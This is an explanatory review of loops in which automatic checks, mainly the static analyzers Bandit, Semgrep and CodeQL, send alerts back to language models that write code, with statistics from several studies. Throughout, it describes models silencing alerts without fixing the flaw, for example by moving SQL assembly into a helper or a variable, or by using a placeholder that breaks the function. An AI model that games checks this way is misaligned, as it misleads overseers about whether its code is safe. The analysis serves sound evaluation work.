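# Fast automatic checks as feedback to language models: what generate-check-retry loops catch and what they miss

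## How a generate-check-retry loop works

A generate-check-retry loop is a way to get safer or more correct output from a language model, a program that writes text or code in reply to a prompt. The model produces an output and an automatic check examines it. If the check finds a violation, the loop sends the check's result back to the model, which tries again, up to a set number of rounds. The check returns pass or fail, often with a reason, and uses few resources compared with a call to the model. It can be a few lines of code that search for a forbidden word, or a large analysis tool that security engineers ran on human-written software before language models existed.

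Suppose a developer asks a model for a web page where people can unsubscribe from a mailing list. The model writes a Python function that takes the email address from the form and pastes it into a database command that deletes the row with that address. The function works on ordinary addresses, but a visitor can type a string that closes the quotation early and adds a condition that is always true, which makes the command delete every row. A static analyzer, which inspects source code for known dangerous patterns without running it, detects that the command is assembled from pieces of text. It returns an alert, which describes one violation by its location, rule and message (line 14, SQL injection, use a parameterized query). The model receives the alert along with its original code and rewrites the function to send the address to the database separately from the command. The analyzer runs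 again and finds nothing, so the developer gets the second version.

The model could also have passed the check by moving the pasting into a helper function, where the analyzer's pattern no longer matches, without fixing the vulnerability. In a silenced alert like this, the warning disappears after a revision but the output is still unsafe.

In pseudocode, with the budget as the largest number of revisions:

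```
1  output = model(task)
2  for round = 0, 1, ..., budget:
3      alerts = check(output)
4      if there are no alerts: release output and stop
5      if round < budget: output = model(task, output, alerts)
6  withhold output
```

The check in line 3 runs again after every revision, and the model's own account of its work does not affect the decision. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that prepares web projects for deployment by testing them against 50 rules, with at most three attempts per problem and five cycles per run. The tool accepts a fix only when the check that raised the alert passes on the files on disk. In a run over 23 sample projects, this re-checking rejected 25 of the 237 fixes recorded as applied.

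### What checks inspect

Checks differ mainly in how much of the output, and of its surroundings, they take into account.

| What the check inspects | A violation it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Format and schema | A reply with a required field missing | Wrong content in the right fields |
| Text patterns | A banned phrase, a password in a file | The same content in another spelling |
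| Code structure | A call to a dangerous function | The values that reach the call at run time |
| Data flow | Text from a web form that reaches a database command | Routes through code outside the analysis |
| Order of events | A payment before the customer's confirmation | Events that the log does not record |
| Program execution | A crash, a wrong result on a test | Inputs that no test tries |
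| A small classifier's score | Text that resembles known abuse | Abuse unlike the training examples |

Code structure here means the syntax tree, which represents a program as nested parts, such as a function call with its arguments. Khalid and colleagues point out that the tree keeps statements in their original order, so a check can also use it to tell whether one call comes before another.

A scan for leaked credentials shows how narrow a useful check can be. A machine-generated key is a long string whose characters occur about equally often, so its Shannon entropy (the average information per character) is higher than that of ordinary names. A string of sixteen different characters scores 4 bits per character, while "password" scores only 2.75, so a check that relied on entropy alone would miss weak passwords like this one.

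Most of these checks are fast because they run on the same machine, read the output once, and depend on only a small part of it. Data-flow analysis takes longer because it has to follow values along many paths. Execution takes as long as the program does, so test systems impose a time limit. When several checks apply, the faster ones can run first, and the loop can stop at the first rejection. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) includes a proof that stopping there leaves the odds of acceptance unchanged and only reduces the number of checks.

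### What can follow a failure

The simplest response to a failed check is to block the output. A gate is a check that runs before an action or edit takes effect and stops it on failure. Checks on payments and file deletions only help if they run at this point. Blocking alone leaves the user without a result, so the system can instead resample, which means discarding the output and sending the original prompt again without mentioning the failure. It can also roll back part of the work, as Khalid and colleagues' tool does when a fix breaks a rule that passed before, or ask for a revision and give the reason, as in the mailing-list example.

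Revision gives the model the most information, but also the most ways to pass the check without completing the task. *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints* (Ma, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car-software component that must run every 10 milliseconds. If the timing entry contains an error, deleting the entry removes the violation along with the behavior the engineer wanted. Ma, Lai and colleagues therefore test each repair against the original task as well as the rules. On 24 railway-modeling tasks, run three times each, 23 of the 72 runs met their strict criterion before repair and 51 met it afterward.

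Overcompliance occurs when a model obeys an alert that does not suit the task. For example, if the task is to empty a folder, a model that obeys a rule against deleting files produces a program that does not work.

### Recall, precision and what gets through

Three quantities describe how well a check separates safe from unsafe outputs. Recall is the share of unsafe outputs that the check flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are unsafe. A false alarm is a flag on an output that is safe in its context, and the false-alarm rate is the share of safe outputs that the check flags. Measuring any of these requires an independent oracle, which is a judge of safety that did not guide the loop.

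*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports results for a final check on 229 runs of an AI agent doing retail tasks. The oracle marked 137 runs as invalid, and the check rejected 83 of them, a recall of 61%. The check also rejected 16 of the 92 correct runs, a false-alarm rate of 17%. Its precision was 84%, since 83 of the 99 runs it rejected were invalid. Of the 130 runs it did not reject, 54 were invalid, or 42%, compared with 60% without the check.

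Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends heavily on how common violations are. If u is the share of outputs that are unsafe, r is recall and f is the false-alarm rate, precision is ur / [ur + (1−u)f]. With r = 0.8 and f = 0.1, precision is 84% when 40% of outputs are unsafe, but 14% when only 2% are. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations, shows this effect at a realistic rate of about 2% invented entries. Between one in six and one in ten flags from the most precise model-based tools were correct, compared with one in 35 to one in 39 from some open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download).

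False alarms waste rounds and can push a model to damage good work. They are common even in simple checks. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that rule-based programs that compare an answer with a reference rejected on average 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics and 42% to 65% in general science. Differences in notation or formatting cause many of these errors. An average can also hide checks that reject everything. In *VerifierBench* (2026), models wrote their own checking programs for agent tasks, and programs that rejected every test case, good or bad, accounted for 88% to 96% of wrong rejections. With such a check, the loop keeps retrying until its budget runs out.

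For safety the more important number is the share of unsafe outputs among those that pass. An output is unsafe with probability u, and the check misses it with probability 1−r, so a fraction u(1−r) of all outputs is unsafe and passes. A fraction (1−u)(1−f) is safe and passes. Hence:

unsafe share among passed outputs = u(1−r) / [u(1−r) + (1−u)(1−f)]

If a check with r = 0.8 and f = 0.1 examines 1,000 outputs with u = 0.4, it passes 80 of the 400 unsafe outputs and 540 of the 600 safe ones. The unsafe share of the outputs that pass is 80 out of 620, or about 13%. If the check's rules hardly cover the flaw in question, so that r = 0.05 and f = 0.01, then 380 unsafe and 594 safe outputs pass. The unsafe share is then about 39%, barely below the 40% without a check. This second check passes 97% of outputs, which anyone who watched only the pass rate would mistake for a good result.

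Under plain resampling, more attempts do not raise the share of passed outputs that are safe. Each attempt has the same odds, so an output that passes on the fifth try is as likely to be unsafe as one that passes on the first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact chance of ending with a safe output after N attempts as A[1 − (1−s)^N], where s is the chance that a single attempt passes and A is the safe share among passed outputs. In the example, s is 0.62 and A is 0.87, so the chance is 54% after one attempt, 75% after two and 86% after five, and it never exceeds 87%. Rerunning a deterministic check on the same output does not help, because it returns the same verdict.

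Retrying lets through more unsafe outputs when tasks vary in difficulty, as real tasks do. Suppose that half the tasks never produce an unsafe output and the other half do so 80% of the time. The average is still 40%, and 13% of the outputs that pass in the first round are still unsafe. But the failures come mostly from the hard half. With unlimited resampling, every hard task eventually produces an output that passes, and 47% of those outputs are unsafe. This raises the overall unsafe share to about 24%.

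In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked for the best number of attempts to allow on programming tasks. They used a benchmark's basic tests as the check and a much larger test set to determine which programs were correct. They counted each correct program as a gain and each wrong program that passed the check as a loss. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even when they ignored the cost of computation. It was zero when the model was weak and the penalty for errors was high.

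The chance of an error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If each accepted step is wrong with probability q, independently of the rest, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives the chance of at least one wrong step in n as 1 − (1−q)^n. If q is 13%, the chance of at least one wrong step in ten is 75%.

Revision needs a different calculation because a revised output is not a new independent sample. In the first example, the check flags 320 unsafe and 60 safe outputs. We can assume one repair round, with illustrative rates that don't come from an experiment. The model fixes 60% of the flagged unsafe outputs, 25% pass the check but remain unsafe, and 15% still fail and are withheld. The flagged safe outputs pass after a harmless edit.

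| Procedure, per 1,000 tasks | Released | Unsafe among released |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 1,000 | 40% |
| Check with recall 0.05, block failures | 974 | 39% |
| Check with recall 0.8, block failures | 620 | 13% |
| Same check, one resampling round (equally hard tasks) | 856 | 13% |
| Same check, one repair round | 952 | 17% |

The repair round releases 952 outputs, about 95% of the total. Of these, 160 are unsafe: 80 that the check missed at the start and 80 whose alerts the model silenced. With the fixed share held at 60%, revision matches resampling's 13% unsafe rate only if the model silences fewer than about 12% of the alerts on unsafe outputs. The check cannot be used to measure that share, because an output passes whether the model fixed the problem or only silenced the alert.

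### Why the verdict comes from outside the model

Having the model check its own answers would make the loop simpler, but it can lower accuracy. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports tests in which models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again. On school arithmetic problems, accuracy after two rounds fell from 75.9% to 74.7% for GPT-3.5 and from 95.5% to 89.0% for GPT-4. On common-sense multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5 rose to 84.3% on the arithmetic problems and 89.7% on the multiple-choice questions. The key did not explain any mistakes, but it kept the model from changing correct answers to wrong ones and, on the multiple-choice questions, also allowed extra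 guesses.

Later results are less negative, but unaided revision still often lowers accuracy. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open-weight models and measured two rates. Recovery is the share of wrong answers that revision corrects, and harm is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. If a is the initial accuracy, the net change is (1−a) × recovery − a × harm. On a yes-or-no reading test, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, yet its accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones. Unaided revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on that test and in 10 of 28 on arithmetic.

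Self-correction works best when answers are easy to verify. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that satisfy them. Such values are much easier to check than to find. After self-correction, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 76% to 94% and Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%. At most 2.1% of answers changed from right to wrong, compared with up to 13% on benchmarks of general reasoning and expert knowledge. When answers are this easy to verify, the model can check them itself, but a short program would do the same with less computation.

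The source of a correction also seems to matter, apart from its content. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier text. Across fourteen open models without special training for long reasoning, accuracy averaged 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own text. Adding the word "Wait" after the error closed most of the gap, so the models had the necessary knowledge but failed to apply it. An alert reaches the model as an outside message, which may be part of why it helps.

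### Revising or starting afresh

Every revision uses a model call that could have gone to a fresh attempt, so a fair comparison gives both approaches equal compute. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* for programs that had failed their tests. With GPT-4 on a set of programming challenges, ten initial programs with one repair each did 5% better than the same total number of independent programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each did 3% worse. The quality of the error explanations limited repair. When human programmers wrote them instead of GPT-4, the share of successful repairs rose from 33% to 53%. *Dr. Boot* (2025) notes a practical advantage of resampling: fresh attempts can run in parallel, while a repair has to wait for the failure.

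*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared revising a program over up to five attempts, using error messages, with making five independent attempts. Revision solved more problems for two models, tied for a third and solved fewer only for the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B (76.8% against 79.9%). It used fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) in every case. Llama 3.3 70B solved 93.3% of the problems with revision and 90.9% without, and revision used about half as many tokens. Most gains came in the first two rounds. Models repaired about 77% of undefined names but only 45% of programs that ran and gave a wrong result.

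*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) used smaller models and a stricter design, with a placebo in which some retries showed the model its failed program and said only that it was wrong. At 1.5 billion parameters, fresh attempts solved 74.9% of the tasks, while retries with either the placebo or the full test output solved 68.8%. Fresh attempts also did better at 3 billion parameters, and the methods tied at 7 billion. Verma attributes the lower scores to anchoring. Models that saw their failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they started afresh.

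The results conflict less than they seem to, because the disadvantage of revision in Verma's data shrinks as the model's first attempts improve, and the one model for which Arimbur found resampling ahead was also the weakest in that comparison. Some doubt remains because Arimbur used deterministic output for revisions but random sampling for fresh attempts. Still, revision seems the better choice when a capable model receives a specific error message. Both studies score success with the same tests that drive the loop, so a program that passes the tests but is wrong elsewhere counts as repaired. For safety checks, this means that neither study measures how often revision silences an alert without fixing the problem.

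### An ancestor and an alternative

Returning failures to a generator is older than language models. In counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and others developed in the 2000s, one component proposes a program and another searches for an input on which the program violates its specification. Every later proposal must handle all the inputs found so far, and the search ends when the second component shows that no violating input remains. In the self-repair study that Solar-Lezama worked on with Olausson, an error message can likewise contain an input that produces a wrong result. The modern loop usually lacks both guarantees of the older method. A language model may bring back an error that it fixed a round earlier, and for most checks, a pass does not prove that no violation exists.

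Constrained decoding instead prevents violations while the model is writing. At each step the system removes the tokens that would break a rule, so a missing bracket or an invalid field name cannot occur. *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation* (Fu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) applied related techniques to security by requiring certain keywords or templates, such as a test that an array index is in range. A small code model then produced code that was both secure and correct 51% of the time, compared with 36% for a version with extra security training and ordinary decoding. Measuring security alone can be misleading, since under one sampling method the security-trained version scored 72% on security but 29% when the code also had to work.

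Constrained decoding requires control over the model's choice of tokens, which companies that sell access to a model seldom offer beyond a fixed output format. It also requires rules that can be applied to an unfinished output. A rule about a complete program, or about how distant parts of a plan relate, can usually be checked only at the end, so Ma and colleagues use both methods. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to [Self-]Correct*, compared the two approaches on a task in which a sentence had to contain given words. The plain model included 91.4% of the words in 0.2 seconds. Up to three corrections by a second, specially trained model raised this to 94.6% in 0.8 seconds, and constrained decoding reached 97.7% in about 2 seconds. Combining the two reached 97.8%, so the corrections added little to constrained decoding.

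## Security warnings returned to a model writing Python

Most research on getting language models to write secure code uses Python. Firouzi and Ghafari found this in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), when they surveyed the previous year's papers in leading software engineering venues. The static analyzers Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL come up repeatedly.

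### How the analyzers find a weakness

Bandit turns a Python program into a syntax tree and runs a set of small tests on the tree's nodes. One test, B608, looks for text that resembles a database command and that the program assembles from parts. It covers several ways of doing this, such as joining strings with a plus sign or inserting a variable into a template. For the mailing-list function in the previous section, the alert would contain roughly this:

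```
line 14     cursor.execute("DELETE FROM subscribers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
rule        B608, hardcoded_sql_expressions
message     Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction
weakness    CWE-89
severity    medium
confidence  medium
```

CWE-89 is the number for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalog of software flaws. Severity rates how much harm the flaw could do, and confidence rates how likely the alert is to be right. According to Bandit's documentation page *B608*, confidence is medium if the SQL text sits inside the call that runs it, and low otherwise. A model could lower the confidence by first storing the text in a variable, which is just as dangerous. If the loop ignored low-confidence alerts, this edit would silence the alert. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) apply such a filter to Bandit in *Static Analysis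 Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*.

Semgrep also matches patterns in the code's structure. Its rules are templates that look much like the code they are meant to find, so a security team can add one without programming a new test.

CodeQL stores the program in a relational database and searches for paths that data can take through it, including paths between functions. In the GitHub discussion *Python SQL Injection not being detected for CWE-089*, a user asked why CodeQL had missed a query that Bandit flagged. A maintainer replied that CodeQL treats building a string as harmless. It reports an injection only if user-controlled data enters the string and the string then reaches code that executes it. The trace can also stop inside a library that CodeQL has no model of, which the maintainer suspected had happened with pandas, a library for data tables. The maintainer guessed that Bandit's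 cruder method gives more results but probably also more false alarms.

The cruder method is also faster, since CodeQL has to build its database before it can trace anything. Lunghi and colleagues run Semgrep, with 225 rules, after every line a model completes. With a fast model, these runs and the restarts they triggered took longer than generating the code. A loop that checks only finished programs needs far fewer runs and restarts.

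### Feedback-driven security patching

Alrashedy, Aljasser and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Patch Security Issues?*, used Bandit in a loop that they call feedback-driven security patching. They collected 470 programming requests from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and gave them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama. The loop runs as follows:

1. The model writes a function. If it fails with a compiler error, the model gets the error message and corrects the function.
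2. Bandit examines the function and produces a report.
3. The model explains the report in ordinary language and proposes several different fixes, still in words.
4. The model rewrites the function according to the first proposal, up to a set number of times, and Bandit checks every rewrite. If alerts remain, the model moves on to the next proposal. The loop stops at the first version without alerts.

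The researchers compared this with simpler methods. In direct prompting, they asked the model whether the function had a security issue and told it to fix any it found. In self-debugging, the model wrote feedback on its own code and then revised it. A third method returned Bandit's report without the proposals. The results for GPT-4 on the 470 requests were:

| Method | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by CodeQL |
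|---|---|---|
| First version | 40.2% | 17.9% |
| Direct prompting | 25.1% | 9.6% |
| Self-debugging | 24.8% | 8.7% |
| Bandit's report alone | 9.3% | 9.1% |
| Feedback-driven patching | 7.4% | 7.7% |

Most of the gain measured by Bandit came from the report itself, and the proposals added about two percentage points. Trying different proposals helped slightly more than retrying the same one. When the model had one attempt at each proposal, 9.5% of the programs still had alerts, compared with 10.0% when it had only one proposal.

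Bandit's feedback looks much less useful when CodeQL checks the programs. Patching beats direct prompting by 17.7 points (about 83 programs) according to Bandit, but by only 1.9 points (about 9 programs) according to CodeQL. On two smaller benchmarks, CodeQL flagged fewer of GPT-4's programs after direct prompting than after patching (4.7% against 6.7%, and 5.8% against 8.3%), although each gap is only three programs. Part of the explanation may be that the loop acts only when Bandit raises an alert, whereas direct prompting asks about any kind of flaw.

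Hard-coded passwords and uncontrolled use of resources were the most common flaws in the first versions of the code, and the models fixed most of them. The flaws that remained most often were SQL injection and operating-system command injection.

The 2023 experiments did not test whether the patched programs still worked. A journal version, *Leveraging Static Analysis for Feedback-Driven Security Patching in LLM-Generated Code* (2025), reports reductions of up to 33 percentage points when measured with Bandit and 12 with CodeQL. The researchers also wrote unit tests for this version, and 182 of 189 patched GPT-4 programs passed them.

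### Adding style rules, weights and tests

In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues gave the same 470 requests to GPT-4o and added functional tests to the loop, along with Pylint, an analyzer that looks for style problems and likely programming errors. In each of up to ten rounds, the loop selects some of the alerts, favoring severe ones, and writes each message into the program next to the line it concerns. GPT-4o then returns a complete new version.

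Every alert has a weight. A security alert counts 30, 20 or 10 points depending on its severity, and any Pylint alert counts 3. The score of a program S is

f(S) = −(sum of the weights of its alerts) if S passes all its tests, and −∞ otherwise.

The loop replaces the current version with a revision only if the revision scores at least as high. It therefore rejects a revision that breaks a working program, even if the analyzers report no warnings. If both versions fail the tests, the loop keeps the one with the lower total weight.

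Blyth and colleagues tried showing GPT-4o one, two, three, five or all alerts per round. With two per round, the setting that left the fewest programs with security alerts, the results were:

| Share of programs with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A security alert from Bandit | 45.1% | 13.4% |
| A readability alert | 85.9% | 18.2% |
| A reliability warning | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| A maintainability alert | 16.7% | 2.2% |
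| A likely programming error | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| All tests passed | 36.7% | 46.6% |

GPT-4o did best where the repair was a small edit in one place. It resolved every alert about a missing time limit on a network request or an unused import, and between 83% and 89% of those about missing documentation. Alerts about likely programming errors were the hardest to resolve. The most common alerts remaining at the end concerned variable names (1,892 cases) and failed imports (746). An import can fail because a library is missing from the machine that runs the check, and editing the program won't install it. Many programs stopped improving after the third or fourth round.

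About 5% of revisions had more security flaws than the version they were meant to improve. The acceptance rule rejects such a revision only if its total weight goes up. For example, a revision that passes its tests, adds one low-severity security alert (10 points) and removes four style alerts (12 points) gets a better score and replaces the previous version.

The rule for failing programs matters because about 63% of the programs failed their tests at the start. For these, the loop compares only the weights of the alerts. Revisions introduced 189 syntax errors across all experiments. A file with a syntax error can't run, but Bandit can't analyze it either, and the Pylint error has a weight of only 3. Such a file could therefore replace a failing program whose single security alert has a weight of 20. The 13.4% in the table covers all programs, more than half of which still failed their tests,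 so it doesn't give the share that both work and have no security alert.

### A revision that clears the alert and breaks the function

One of the 470 requests asks for a function that counts the rows in a table of an SQLite database, given the database file and the table's name. SQLite is a small database engine that programs can include as a library. Blyth and colleagues use this request to illustrate their loop. GPT-4o's first version inserted the table name into the command, and Bandit raised the SQL injection alert. The relevant lines before and after the revision are:

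```
before    query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
          cursor.execute(query)

after     cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

The question mark is a parameter, a placeholder for a value that the program sends separately, as in the repair of the mailing-list function. The database interprets the command before it fills in the value, so the value cannot change what the command does.

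This repair does not work for a table name. According to SQLite's *Documentation Source Text* (2015), parameters can replace values such as strings and numbers, but not the names of tables and columns. Debian's *cintro.html*, the manual for a later release, states the same restriction. A reply in *SELECT using variables*, a thread on SQLite's user forum, explains that SQLite plans how to execute a query before it receives the values, and it needs the table name to do so.

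The revised command therefore fails for every table. The function catches the database error, prints a message and returns None, Python's empty value, so the program keeps running without producing a count. Bandit raises no alert because the command is a fixed string. Blyth and colleagues say the revision resolved two issues and left only the missing description at the top of the file to fix.

Their loop would reject this revision if the first version passed its tests, because the revision would fail them. But the first version might have failed for an unrelated reason, such as a function name that didn't match the tests, since the requests often don't specify one. In that case the loop would keep the broken revision, because it removes the injection alert. That alert accounts for 20 of the 26 points from the three alerts shown to GPT-4o, and the other two are style problems worth 3 points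 each.

A correct repair would have the function look up which tables the database contains, refuse any other name, and insert the approved name into the command. But this version still assembles a command from parts, and B608 does not check whether the program validated the name first. Bandit would therefore raise the same alert, which would now be a false alarm. A loop that stops when Bandit finds nothing would accept the version that never works and keep sending back the safe one.

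This may explain some of the SQL injection alerts that remained in the earlier study. Alrashedy and colleagues examined seven GPT-4 programs that Bandit still flagged after patching, three of them for SQL injection. They judged the proposed fixes to be valid and concluded that the model had failed to apply them. Two of the three sets of proposals they print for such cases suggest validating the table name, because SQLite accepts no placeholder for one. Bandit would still have raised B608 on a program that did this, so its alerts cannot show whether GPT-4 followed the advice.

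Tests catch the broken version only if they run the query on a real database. The unit tests for the journal version replaced databases and other outside systems with stand-ins. A stand-in that accepts any command would return a row count for the invalid query "SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?" just as it would for a valid one.

### Scoring a loop with its own analyzer

Both studies measure success mainly by the drop in the number of programs that Bandit flags. The feedback to the model also came from Bandit, and its alerts determined which revisions the loop kept. A program that no longer triggers alerts therefore counts as a success even if it is still insecure, and the programs most likely to remain flawed are those with weaknesses that Bandit has no rule for.

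A second analyzer is a better test but still an unreliable one. Firouzi and Ghafari had reviewers check each of 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o for one specific weakness, which they found in 39%. CodeQL had 34% recall and 67% precision, while Semgrep had 54% recall and 52% precision. By these figures, about 32% of the programs CodeQL passed were vulnerable, not far below the 39% among all programs. CodeQL's 7.7% for feedback-driven patching is therefore probably well below the true share of vulnerable programs. Two analyzers can also make the same mistakes. Bandit and Semgrep share rules for several common patterns, and Lunghi and colleagues found that the two tools' alert rates rose and fell together.

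Feedback from analyzers looks less effective when security is judged without relying on an analyzer's rules. Lunghi and colleagues retested feedback-driven patching and other methods that use analyzer alerts. On one benchmark, the share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but security, as measured by an independent oracle, improved significantly in only two.

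## The same kind of loop judged by independent security tests

Lunghi and colleagues compared the patching loop with several other methods, two of which interrupt the model while it is writing the program. For one of the three models tested, some of the methods produced more programs that both worked and were secure. For the other two, the methods mainly reduced the number of alerts.

### Three benchmarks and their oracles

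The researchers chose three sets of Python tasks that differ in how closely an analyzer's alerts match real insecurity.

*Toward Secure Code Generation* (2024) introduced SecEvalPlus, a set of 140 tasks, ten for each of 14 types of weakness. Every task has tests for both ordinary behavior and security. In one task about command injection, the insecure solution pastes input into a shell command, while the secure one passes the input as a separate argument. Many of the weaknesses have no recognizable pattern in the code, so analyzers seldom flag the solutions.

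*BaxBench* (2025) tests web applications by starting each one in a container, an isolated environment with its own network address, and then running functional tests and real attacks against it. An application counts as insecure if at least one attack succeeds. Lunghi and colleagues used the 84 tasks that need only a single Python file. The most common alert on these tasks contradicts the task description.

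RiskyPy is the most favorable of the three for analyzers. The study used a version with 73 tasks, and *RiskyPy* (Chenail-Larcher, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) describes the automated process behind a larger version with 101. A model writes a task that involves risky operations, such as running shell commands or reading XML files, but doesn't mention security. The process keeps the task only if a small model can write a working solution and Bandit or Semgrep flags a stronger model's solution.

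RiskyPy has no security tests, so GPT-5.1 judged whether each program worked and whether an attacker could exploit it. To validate the security verdicts, two engineers independently labeled 50 programs. They agreed on only 33, and one called 30 programs secure while the other called 17 secure. GPT-5.1 agreed with the two engineers on 74% and 72% of the programs, and it matched their shared label on 28 of the 33 they agreed on. It is therefore about as reliable as another engineer, but differences of a few percentage points on RiskyPy mean little.

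Three open-weight models wrote the programs. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024, have 14 and 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, released in September 2026, has 552 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them for each token it generates (DeepSeek, 2026).

The researchers compared six strategies with a baseline in which the model simply writes the program. Two were versions of feedback-driven patching, one with Bandit and one with Semgrep. In Self-Refine, the model critiques and revises its own program without an analyzer. PromSec uses a neural network to alter a graph of the program and a language model to rewrite the code to match. It uses Bandit only to score the program and determine when to stop. The last two strategies, Comment and Steering, are the researchers' own. Every strategy had at most five rounds.

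### Interrupting the model while it writes

Comment and Steering both run Semgrep each time the model completes a line, provided that the code so far is valid Python. Steering works as follows:

1. If Semgrep raises an alert, the system stops the model and deletes the flagged line and everything after it.
2. The system adds the alert to the end of the prompt, together with the type of weakness and a recommended fix. The prompt tells the model to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.
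3. The model continues from the last remaining line.
4. If the same alert comes back, the system deletes the whole program and the model starts again with the alert in its prompt.

The full restart lets the model change an early decision. A model tends to use a package it has imported, so deleting only a later line may lead to the same alert. The prompt holds at most two alerts, and a new one replaces the oldest. If an alert remains after five rollbacks, the model finishes the program without further checks.

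In Comment, the model writes a short comment before each block of code to announce what comes next. After an alert, the system returns to the last such comment before the flagged line and adds another below it with Semgrep's message. The added comment is in the first person, as if the model had written it. Comment gives no recommended fix. For a program that reads an uploaded XML file, the two methods would do roughly this:

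```
first attempt   # We will now read the uploaded invoice.
                import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET        (alert)

Comment         # We will now read the uploaded invoice.
                # I will avoid this issue: [Semgrep's message]
                (the model continues here)

Steering        # We will now read the uploaded invoice.
                (the model continues here; the prompt now
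                contains the alert and a recommended fix)
```

In the patching loop, the model must rewrite the whole program for every attempted fix. Interrupting the model saves tokens because it keeps the code written before the problem. However, Semgrep then checks only a fragment each time, and CodeQL would be too slow to run after every line.

*ROCODE* (2024) describes an earlier method that also rolls back unfinished code, but after compiler and run-time errors. It then lowers the probability of the tokens that contributed to the error, which requires the same kind of model access as constrained decoding. Comment and Steering only need to stop the model and send it different text.

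### How well alerts identified insecure programs

Feedback can only help with weaknesses that the analyzer reports. Lunghi and colleagues therefore compared the alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with each benchmark's oracle, using only baseline programs that worked. The false-alarm rates and the last row in this table for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash follow from their published figures:

| | SecEvalPlus | BaxBench | RiskyPy |
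|---|---|---|---|
| Working programs, three runs | 347 | 166 | 211 |
| Insecure | 62.0% | 41.0% | 45.5% |
| Recall | 4.2% | 32.4% | 93.8% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.3% | 35.7% | 86.1% |
| Precision | 75.0% | 38.6% | 47.6% |
| Insecure among programs without alerts | 61.5% | 42.2% | 27.3% |

On SecEvalPlus, a program without alerts was almost as likely to be insecure as any other. Recall was at most 5.6% for all three models, so even a loop that fixed every flagged weakness would leave more than 94% of the insecure programs unchanged. On BaxBench, the analyzers flagged secure applications slightly more often than insecure ones.

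Recall on RiskyPy ranged from 80% to 94%, but this is weak evidence of the analyzers' quality because the benchmark includes only tasks on which they had already raised alerts. They also flagged most of the secure programs. Across the three models, precision was 48% to 61%, while 46% to 58% of all working programs were insecure. An alert therefore raised the chance that a program was insecure by only about a twentieth. Programs without alerts were more likely to be secure, but only 22 of DeepSeek's 211 working programs had none.

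Even these recall figures are optimistic, because an insecure program counts as caught if the analyzer raises any alert, even if it flagged a harmless line and missed the real flaw.

Alerts were more informative in the 1,080 programs that Firouzi and Ghafari examined. When CodeQL and Semgrep both flagged a program, the alert was correct 76% of the time, compared with the 39% of all programs that were vulnerable. But the two tools agreed on only 30% of the vulnerable programs. Semgrep's totals were also misleading, because it passed 60% of the programs and reviewers judged 61% secure, yet only 65% of its individual verdicts were correct. Both analyzers passed one program that was supposed to redirect visitors only to pages on example.com. The program checked the text of the address but not the actual destination, so an address containing "example.com@evil.com" could send the visitor to evil.com.

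In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) attacked programs that analyzers had passed. Of 1,355 Python files from three security datasets, 654 had no alerts from Bandit or Semgrep. A language model looked for possible weaknesses in these files and then tried to exploit the ones it found. It succeeded in 83 of the 654 files (12.7%). In 15 cases the weakness was a predictable random number generator, a type that neither analyzer flagged anywhere in the collection.

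This percentage doesn't carry over to ordinary code. One dataset of deliberately risky programs supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed weaknesses, and the same small model both proposed and confirmed them. The model may also have missed some weaknesses, because it tried to exploit only those it had already proposed.

### Gains and costs

DeepSeek-V4.1-flash was the only model that benefited significantly, and only on RiskyPy. Its results there were:

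| Strategy | Working and secure | Working | Secure | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 52.5% | 96.3% | 54.3% | 1× | 1× |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 77.6% | 1.7× | 9.6× |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 60.3% | 1.9× | 5.4× |
| Patching with Bandit | 66.2% | 77.6% | 86.8% | 9.8× | 8.0× |
| Patching with Semgrep | 61.6% | 71.7% | 88.6% | 8.5× | 7.0× |
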